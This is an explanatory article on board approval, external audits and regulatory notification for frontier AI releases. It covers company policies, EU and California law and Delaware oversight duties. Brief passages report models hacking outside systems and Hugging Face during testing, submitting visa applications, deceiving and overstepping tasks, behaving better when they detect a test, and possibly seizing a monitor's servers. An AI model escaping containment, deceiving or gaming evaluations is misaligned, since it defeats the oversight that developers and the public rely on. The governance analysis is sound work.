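# Board approval, external audit and regulatory notification for critical-risk AI systems

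## What are the three controls, and which AI systems call for them?

Board approval, external audit and regulatory notification are three controls on a company's decision to build, use or release a dangerous AI system. Board approval means that the company's directors, or a committee of them, decide whether the system may go ahead. An external audit is an independent outsider's examination of whether the company's claims and practices meet stated criteria. Notification means telling a public authority about a model, a release or an incident. Banks and airlines have worked under versions of all three for decades. These controls have only recently been applied to AI, mostly to frontier developers, the few companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) that train models at or near the highest level of capability.

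In the broad sense, a critical-risk AI system is one whose misuse or failure could cause severe, large-scale harm, whichever law or company policy applies the label. Laws and policies use very different criteria, so one can place a system in its highest risk class while another doesn't cover it at all.

### Boards, auditors and regulators

A board of directors is a small group that shareholders elect to govern a company. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it keeps the largest decisions, such as a merger, for itself. In most large listed companies, the majority of directors are not employees. They meet several times a year and depend heavily on papers that managers write for them. Boards hand detailed work to committees, which are groups of directors with a defined task, such as a safety committee.

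A board can control AI through an approval gate, a point that a system may not pass until a named person or body approves it based on stated evidence. A company can place the gate before public release, or earlier, before its own staff begin to use the model. If the company leaves the decision to the chief executive or a panel of senior staff and tells the directors afterwards, the board has oversight but does not approve the system itself.

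In an external audit, someone outside the company checks the evidence for its claims. For company accounts, managers prepare the figures, and an outside accounting firm examines the underlying records against published standards and signs an opinion. The firm cannot run the company or change the figures. Its influence depends on what it can refuse to sign and who reads the refusal. An AI safety auditor checks other claims, such as that the company tested a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, or that the safeguards on the released version work as described. In both fields, the company usually chooses and pays the auditor.

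A regulator is a public body with legal powers over private firms. Depending on the law, its officials may demand documents, inspect premises, impose fines or ban a product. Notification rules set out what a company must tell these officials and when. A notice gives officials the chance to ask questions while the answers can still affect their decisions. It also leaves a dated record they can compare with the company's later statements, though it does not make a model safer by itself.

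### Neighbouring terms

Internal review is done by the company's own staff, who have the fullest access and can start months before any outsider but answer to the executives who want to release the product. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report of 29 September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. External auditors are less dependent on executives, who cannot order them to drop a finding but may decline to hire the same firm again.

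An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. For example, testers might give a model a simulated corporate network and count how often it breaks in. An audit checks whether the company ran the tests it had promised, whether it ran them on the version it released, and whether any worrying score reached the person with authority to stop the release. A company can fail an audit even if its evaluations were accurate, for instance because it tested an early version and shipped a later one. An audit may include evaluations, but an outside laboratory does not audit a company just by running one.

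Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) proposes that developers evaluate AI systems, qualified third parties assess them and governments test for the gravest risks, with more outside scrutiny as the risk grows. Microsoft wants the government tests to be compulsory before the most advanced models are released.

That demand is close to the boundary between notification and licensing. Under a licence, a company must wait for permission. An aircraft maker, for example, cannot deliver a new type of airliner until the aviation authority has certified the design. Under a notification duty, the company informs the authority and carries on. European data protection law, for instance, generally requires companies to report data breaches within 72 hours of learning of them. Compulsory testing falls somewhere between the two, and it becomes a licence only if officials can refuse the release because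 of a bad result.

Current US federal policy on new models is weaker than either. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that sets up a voluntary review before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*). Developers may give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models during a 30-day window, but the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). In August, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish its framework for vetting the models, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough the review is.

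### Competing meanings of "critical risk"

OpenAI uses "Critical" as a formal rating. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, sets High and Critical thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is rated High if it could expand existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. "Severe harm" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

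The criteria for a Critical rating differ by field. In cybersecurity, one way a model can reach Critical is by finding unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and building working attacks on them, given suitable tools but no human help. In self-improvement, one test is whether the model brings about a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. A High rating calls for safeguards before release, while a Critical rating also calls for them during development, so the controls begin before there is a product to release.

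The European Union's AI Act has two classes that readers often confuse. One of them, "high-risk", applies to AI systems and depends on their use. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside certification, such as a lift or a medical device, or if it serves one of a list of sensitive purposes, including hiring, credit scoring, policing and running critical infrastructure. The list has exceptions for systems that pose no significant risk. It sets no numerical threshold, so a small program that ranks job applicants can be high-risk.

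The term "systemic risk" applies to general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. It refers to large-scale effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society that stem from the most advanced capabilities. Nobody can measure these effects directly from a model, so lawmakers chose the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

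California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) uses both a compute threshold and a harm threshold. A frontier model is one whose training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of three ways: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects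 how California implements the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad.

Most companies that use AI know the word "critical" from their ordinary risk registers. A common scheme scores each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiplies the two scores. The top tier, "critical" or "extreme", often starts at 15 or 20 out of 25. Each company sets the scale by its own losses, so a shop's chatbot that regularly promises refunds the shop doesn't owe (likelihood 5, impact 4) scores 20.

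| Label | Who sets it | What it attaches to | Numerical trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical capability | OpenAI, in its own policy | What a model can do | Severe harm: thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars; for self-improvement, also a fivefold speed-up |
| High-risk | EU law | The use of a system | None |
| Systemic risk | EU law | A general-purpose model | Presumption above 10²⁵ training operations |
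| Catastrophic risk | California law | Harm from a frontier model | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion, in one incident; model above 10²⁶ operations |
| Critical or extreme | Each company's risk managers | Any business risk | Often a score of 15 or 20 out of 25 |

Because of these differences, a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train falls under the European presumption but outside California's definition of a frontier model. An incident that killed 200 people could meet California's harm threshold but would fall well short of OpenAI's. Only the European rules cover the hiring program.

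The corporate scheme multiplies likelihood by impact, which can keep rare disasters from reaching the board. A catastrophe with the lowest likelihood and the highest impact scores 1 × 5 = 5, below a frequent nuisance at 4 × 2 = 8. A company that scored a frontier model in its usual register could therefore place it well below the tier that goes to the directors. OpenAI's thresholds avoid this by starting from what the model can do, however unlikely its misuse seems. Compute thresholds let a developer know early whether it will cross them, but they are crude, since a smaller model with better training methods may be more dangerous.

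### The White House accord

The broadest US commitment to these controls is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short document whose text is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The executives were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Later statements list Musk's company as SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

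"Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), not a term for a machine that surpasses human minds. He ordered federal agencies to adopt the name on the day of the signing.

The signing followed a run of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached beyond their test environments. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) connects these incidents with a clause on models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The fullest account of the wording is in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report from the news agency ANI. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of controls and audits. These had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable after the companies met with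 its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

| Layer | What the company undertakes | Timetable of 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models (whether they behave as their makers intend) in training and in use, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats | Announce a roadmap by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
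| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any faults | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | Oversee the other layers, receive their reports and make sure that the company deals with problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

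An audit needs criteria, but the companies may hire their auditors a month before they have minimum standards for an auditor to apply. They will also write those standards themselves. The deadline for the board committee's meeting is less binding than the others. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies promise only that they "will aim to" hold the meeting, so a company that tries and fails has not broken its promise. Stan (2026) observed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the audits have no completion date. A signatory could therefore meet every deadline without an auditor having reported anything.

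The layer for outside scrutiny also blurs the difference between audit and evaluation, since it allows an "auditor or evaluator" to do the work. Checking whether controls operate as intended is an auditor's task, and a firm that only measured what a model can do would not have performed it. The board committee supervises and receives reports, but none of the four layers requires it to approve a release, so a company can follow all four and leave that decision to its chief executive.

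Trump called the accord "morally binding", but there is no penalty for breaking it and nobody is responsible for enforcing it. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the administration announced no enforcement mechanism and that Trump left the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, off his list of bodies that could deal with bad actors. Ordinary law still applies. A company that falsely told customers it had completed an audit might face a deception claim, but the claim would rest on the false statement and not on the accord.

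Trump argued that the companies should police themselves because the models are so complex that outsiders can hardly get into them. If he is right, that counts against the accord's reliance on outside auditors as much as against regulators. Among the signatories, Amodei and Zuckerberg both called the accord a start, and the text leaves room for the companies and the government to turn its steps into law later. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, Basu reports. Duball cites Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who saw no substitute for legal liability and regulation.

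No layer of the accord obliges a company to notify a public authority about a new model, a failed control or an accident. Technical teams and auditors report to the board committee, and their reports go no further. Statutes in California and the EU impose their own filing duties. The federal task force began to address incidents separately in October, after a case in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, reports that this case prompted the task force's first action. By the middle of the month, the task force was telling AI companies to report such incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The December timetable added no reporting duty to the accord.

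## Who can stop a release, and what power does the board have?

Companies use the phrase "board oversight" for four different powers. Directors may have a right to be told about a release, before or after it happens. They may have a right to be consulted, in which case the chief executive must hear them but can still go ahead. They may hold a veto, which stops a release if they use it. Or the company may need their approval before it can go ahead with a release, and only this fourth power is an approval gate.

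Directors can stop a release with either a veto or an approval requirement, but only an approval requirement stops it when they do nothing. Suppose a model is ready on Monday, the safety committee next meets in three weeks, and nobody has sent its members the test results. If the committee has only a veto, the model is released before it meets. An approval requirement would delay the release and give managers who want it a reason to get the results to the committee quickly.

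Every board can, in effect, veto a release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts the board in charge of a company's whole business. A majority of directors can therefore order the chief executive to hold back a product and dismiss one who refuses. That power depends on how well informed the directors are and how willing they are to confront management. Company policies matter because they determine who sees the evidence and when.

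### OpenAI

Before OpenAI releases a frontier model, its staff test what the model can do and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model crosses one of the company's danger thresholds, a Safeguards Report covers the protections around it and the risk that remains once they are in place. The reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones. The final decision belongs to the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates.

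The group has little independent power. Altman or his delegate appoints its chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can also make decisions without it. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster", so it cannot delay a launch by withholding its advice.

The board oversees releases through its Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman sat on the committee when the board created it in May 2024 and left that September. Under the framework, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports, while the full board may reverse a decision. The framework does not require the directors' approval before a release.

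An agreement with California has since strengthened the committee's position. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a commercial arm, which it turned into a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated social purpose) in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed them not to object to the change, and both set conditions.

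The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the committee in the nonprofit and keeps its chair off the company's board. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not the financial interests of shareholders.

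The power to halt a model that passes matters because OpenAI's thresholds cover only three kinds of danger. A model could stay below all of them and still be unsafe to release, for instance because it deceives its users. Deception was one of the reasons OpenAI gave in September 2026 for cancelling the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had scored poorly on alignment tests and was more prone than earlier models to deceive and to overstep its task. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). The cancellation is evidence that OpenAI will hold back a model it had planned to sell, but not that directors had to force the decision. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave the company credit but argued that a private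 firm should not be the one to decide.

Much of what the memorandum grants already existed. It states that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases, and that the approval right is "consistent with current practice". The memorandum does change who can hold OpenAI to these terms. The nonprofit must now notify the attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority, OpenAI cannot end the agreement alone, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), expected the committee to have a "pretty active role".

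It is still unclear whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval before a release. The term "approval right" suggests that it does, but OpenAI has not published the contract. It also has not explained which actions count as "safety and security", as Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that monitors the restructuring, points out. The Preparedness Framework predates the restructuring and does not mention the committee's power to halt a release. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It was still applying the framework in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time.

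OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in 2026 to meet Californian and European law. It provides for models to "be approved" for use without naming who approves them, and refers readers to the older framework for details. The committee receives material changes to the policy "for oversight". For European purposes, the directors of an Irish subsidiary are responsible for overseeing systemic risk.

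The best evidence of how this works in practice comes from Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for more data before its "final review", which delayed the release. He reported no pushback. His testimony shows that the committee reviews at least some models before release, but leaves open why it wanted the two delays and whether a release would have waited had the committee stayed silent.

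Power over releases also does little about dangers that arise before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in internal testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had been making safety decisions about those tests for weeks, and on 27 June responders advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew of the earlier containment failures. OpenAI later assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

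### Anthropic

Anthropic's directors normally hear about a decision after managers have made it. Under version 3.4 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, internal experts draft a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what it means for development and release. They then send their decision, the report and their colleagues' criticisms to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with no financial stake in the company.

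The policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the Risk Report only when marginal risk analysis plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead. Marginal risk analysis is Anthropic's term for arguing that a model is acceptable partly because rivals' models create much of the same danger anyway. The rule adds outside scrutiny where commercial pressure is most likely to distort judgement, since any developer in a race can point to its competitors.

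The board's approval power is narrow, however. Managers write the report, so they have a lot of influence over whether the argument counts as major. The directors also approve the report rather than a particular model. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not require the directors to approve that analysis.

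Earlier versions of the policy gave directors a firmer rule to enforce. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the original promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Managers now explain why a model's benefits justify its risks. Directors can check whether a promised safeguard exists far more easily than they can overrule that judgement.

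The board must approve changes to the policy, in consultation with the trust, and it receives quarterly updates on staff reports of possible violations. In April 2026, Anthropic allowed the trust to request an external review of a Risk Report, gave it a say in choosing the reviewers, and promised it regular briefings (Anthropic, 2026). These changes give the trustees better information but don't let them block a model.

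The trust's main power is over the board. Stokel-Walker (2026) writes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that it can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Shareholders elect the other three, and when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, its founders kept 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Outside investors have little leverage. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, provides for several classes of share. Lichtenberg (2026) counted five in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, with only one for sale.

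On these numbers, the trust's four appointees could outvote the other directors and order Amodei to hold back a model. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders control the company through a special share, that they and the employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust takes over only once enough founders have left. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no "explicit mandate" for managers to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

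### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers leave the release decision to managers, at least in the frameworks they published in 2025. Google DeepMind's framework is the most formal. When a model reaches one of its "critical capability levels", staff prepare a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe in its intended use. General release must wait until a corporate governance body finds the case adequate. The bodies Google names are internal councils, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, not committees of Alphabet's directors.

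Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 relies on "senior-level decision-makers", who review assessments by internal and outside researchers. Meta commits to stop developing a model if it rates the risk critical, and not to release a model it rates high-risk until it has reduced the risk. xAI, now part of SpaceX, planned in its August 2025 framework to make a named "risk owner" responsible for each main risk, but did not assign any person or body to approve releases.

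| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who else can stop a release | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group (internal) | Chief executive or delegate | Safety and Security Committee; the board | The committee, which can demand reports |
| Anthropic | Internal experts | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, under general company law; board and trust, if the case leans on marginal risk | Board and trust, after the decision |
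| Google DeepMind | Safety staff | Internal councils | Alphabet's board, under general company law | Governments, in some severe cases, as an aim |
| Meta | Internal and outside researchers | Senior managers | The board, under general company law | Nobody named |
| xAI | Risk owners | Nobody named | SpaceX's board, under general company law | Authorities, possibly, if harm is imminent |

General company law offers little protection at these three companies, because their founders control the votes that elect the directors. Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and holds a majority of the votes, so a director who blocked the release of a model he backed could lose their seat at the next election. All three companies have promised an independent board committee under the White House accord.

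### What the law expects of directors

A company can rewrite its own policy, but its directors also owe legal duties. In Delaware these include a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company accused of paying doctors for referrals. The court reasoned that directors must try in good faith to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they have such a system and consciously fail to monitor it. The claimant has to show bad faith, not just carelessness, and for two decades most of these claims failed before trial.

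*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made claims that directors had failed in their oversight more credible. Three people died after the ice-cream maker Blue Bell sold products contaminated with listeria. The shareholder who sued alleged that no board committee dealt with food safety, that managers had no set process for reporting on it to the directors, and that the minutes showed no regular discussion of it, even though managers had received a string of bad test results. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed. It held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, and that the managers' routine compliance work did not show that the board had tried to monitor it.

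Delaware's Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people. Boeing's own employees had helped to certify the airliner on the regulator's behalf. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the directors had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge allowed the claim against the directors to continue, and the parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Both courts decided only that the allegations, if true, would be enough to hold the directors liable.

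These cases give boards much more reason to get information than to require their own approval for releases. A board that set up a safety committee, discussed safety regularly and followed up warnings would probably satisfy the duty even if the chief executive made every release decision alone. The remedy also comes late, and because shareholders sue on the company's behalf, the money goes to the company rather than the people it harmed.

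A frontier developer, like Blue Bell, depends heavily on one kind of product, so a court could well treat the safety of its models as mission critical. Delaware judges have been more reluctant to punish directors for misjudging business risk than for ignoring the law. California's SB 53 may matter here because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A director who ignored signs that the company was breaking its own framework would therefore also be ignoring a possible breach of the law. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that senior executives also owe the duty of oversight, within their own areas. That would cover the people who make release decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic. SpaceX is outside this body of law because it moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024.

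Public-benefit status changes the directors' aims more than anyone's power to enforce them. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who gave up large profits for the public good would have to explain how this served shareholders in the long run. Directors of a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. They could therefore justify an expensive delay more easily, but they could also justify a release, because the law protects any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement might make. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over how directors strike this balance, and they generally need to own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

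OpenAI's mission-only rule is stricter because it excludes shareholders' profits from consideration on safety or security issues. California's attorney general can also enforce it without owning shares.

### Two tests of formal power

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before either company released them. In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some users of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to the *New York Times* in 2024. Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4 in India, then confirmed his account.

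OpenAI's directors learned of the lapse by accident. According to *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, an employee told one of them about it in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which neither Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned it. The joint safety board had the strongest of the four powers on paper, but Microsoft's engineers could start the test without its approval, and nobody was responsible for telling OpenAI's directors when they did. An approval rule needs either a technical lock that keeps the model offline until someone records the approval, or a person outside the product team who checks that approval was given.

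The directors' distrust of Altman led to a larger test of the board's power a year later. On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed him for not being "consistently candid" with it. Its legal position was about as strong as a board's can be, because it controlled the company and investors had no vote, including Microsoft, which had committed some $13 billion. Within days more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of staff shares that the crisis put in doubt. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

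Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. The crisis therefore did not directly test whether a board can stop a model, but it did show that directors need employees to carry out their orders and investors to keep paying for computing power. Both groups give up far less when a board delays one model for a month than when it removes a popular chief executive, and Kolter's two delays apparently met no resistance. An order to cancel a flagship product before a share sale would come closer to the conditions of 2023.

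### Independence, money and information

Those who expect the current structures to hold can point out that OpenAI's promises are now commitments to an attorney general and that its safety committee has used its authority at least twice. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, considers the final terms stronger than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have handed out grants. Even Not For Private Gain, which regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, considers the mission-only rule the most important concession the states obtained.

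Aprill also doubts that rules are enough, because so many of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. "It's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits," she told Stokel-Walker. Frazier has a similar worry about Anthropic's trust, whose first members the founders helped to choose. He called it "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Trustees without shares have no personal fortune at stake, but they are not necessarily independent of the founders in outlook.

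Until recently, OpenAI's nonprofit and company boards had nearly the same members. Under the conditions announced in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), at least two directors, including Kolter, were to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year. The nonprofit reached that number in September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. Two other recent appointees, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are notable OpenAI customers. Even directors who serve only the nonprofit face financial pressure, because its stake in the company pays for its charitable work, and a long delay to a major model could reduce the value of that stake, now close to $200 billion.

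The committee's limited capacity may be a more immediate problem than its motives. Its members are part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although the memorandum entitles it to reasonable staff and resources free of charge. Without staff of their own, directors depend on what managers choose to send them and on employees willing to speak up.

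In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, former employees Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that colleagues who used to raise safety concerns openly and consult outside experts had become afraid to do either. If so, the Safety and Security Committee may hear about fewer problems from staff. The three wrote to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment teams. They deny being the source of a leak to the press, and they have an obvious interest in the dispute.

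## What should a board examine before it approves?

Part-time directors can judge only the information they receive, so much of a board's power depends on its decision file, the documents that directors read before they vote on a release and that an auditor, regulator or court can read afterwards. No law lists everything that belongs in this file. The closest precedents are OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines on safety documentation, the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and US guidance on the statistical models that banks use.

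Each leaves gaps when a board uses it for this purpose. OpenAI wrote its guidelines for training runs, and executives apply them. Signing the EU Code is voluntary, although CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter's minimum standard far stricter than current industry practice. The bank guidance has the longest history. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced a version from 2011, but it excludes generative AI and AI agents, and a bank faces no criticism merely for departing from it. The guidance is still the best of the three on how an institution can question a model its own staff want to use.

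### How a safety case works

The main document in the file should be a safety case, like those Google DeepMind's staff write for its internal councils. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a defensible argument that applies to a particular setting. The author starts with one overall claim, such as "this model is acceptably safe to sell to business customers", and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. One smaller claim might be that the model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon, supported by test results. Another might be that safeguards stop most attempts at cybercrime, supported by a record of how testers attacked them.

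A director can pick any claim, trace it to the evidence, and ask whether the conclusion would still hold if that claim were false. This is harder with a collection of test reports, because the director has to work out how the results fit together.

British regulators have required safety cases from offshore oil operators since the early 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed the same method for AI and suggested that governments could use the cases to check compliance with future rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* supports the weaker requirement of "structured safety documentation" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can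 yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in complex new ways at each level of capability.

Even in established fields, a safety case can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and the 14 people on board were killed. Its manufacturer had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. The argument had the right form, but the people who prepared it had set out to document a conclusion they already held. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that they had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and that they had left some 40% of the hazards open.

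AI developers face the same temptation but have weaker evidence. Engineers know how often many aircraft parts fail, but nobody can work out a large model's behaviour from its components. Developers have to test a sample of that behaviour instead, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it than in use.

OpenAI's guidelines address the first of these weaknesses by requiring a "dissent report", according to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜. Someone other than the safety case's author writes the dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and assesses the risk independently. The training team must reply. Three senior people then review the case: the head of the research department or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run. However, all three work for the chief executive, so directors should receive the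 dissent report and the reply, not only be told that nobody used a veto.

### What belongs in the file

**Intended uses and users.** The file should open with who will get the model, what they may do with it and which tools it can operate. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that sound development begins with a clear statement of purpose, and warns that using a model beyond that purpose adds uncertainty and risk. Every later item depends on this statement. For example, a filter that works well in a chat window may be of little use once the same model can browse the web and run code for hours. The EU chapter covers models, not the AI systems built on them, so directors also need a description of the product.

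Managers should show the board the model's capability results alongside thresholds that the company set before testing. Under the EU Code, as reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, signatories specify their criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed with development, sale or use. If the company sets a threshold after it sees the score, people who want the release can find reasons to call the score acceptable.

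OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses a fixed baseline in its middle tier for biological and chemical threats, which a model reaches if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI compared each model with the latest rival instead, the measured help could stay small while the whole industry's models became more dangerous. But the framework has no working thresholds for harmful manipulation, and most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory. A board needs to know where a threshold is missing, because without one no test result would count as a failure.

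Directors should also know how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that company policies call for tests designed to do this. But testers have limited time, and users may later find better prompts or connect better tools. OpenAI therefore treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has sometimes acted as though a model had crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. The file should list each such case, along with the exact version staff tested.

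The board should examine the safeguards and the results of testers' attacks on them, because directors can learn very little about how well a safeguard works from a description of it. They need to know who attacked it, for how long and with what access, which attacks succeeded, and whether the same attackers tried again after the repair. OpenAI's guidelines cover three layers: training that discourages bad behaviour, containment that keeps the model inside a closed environment, and monitoring that catches what gets past both. The file should report on each layer separately and then on whether one failure could defeat several. For instance, a monitor running on the same servers as the model may be useless if the model gains control of those servers.

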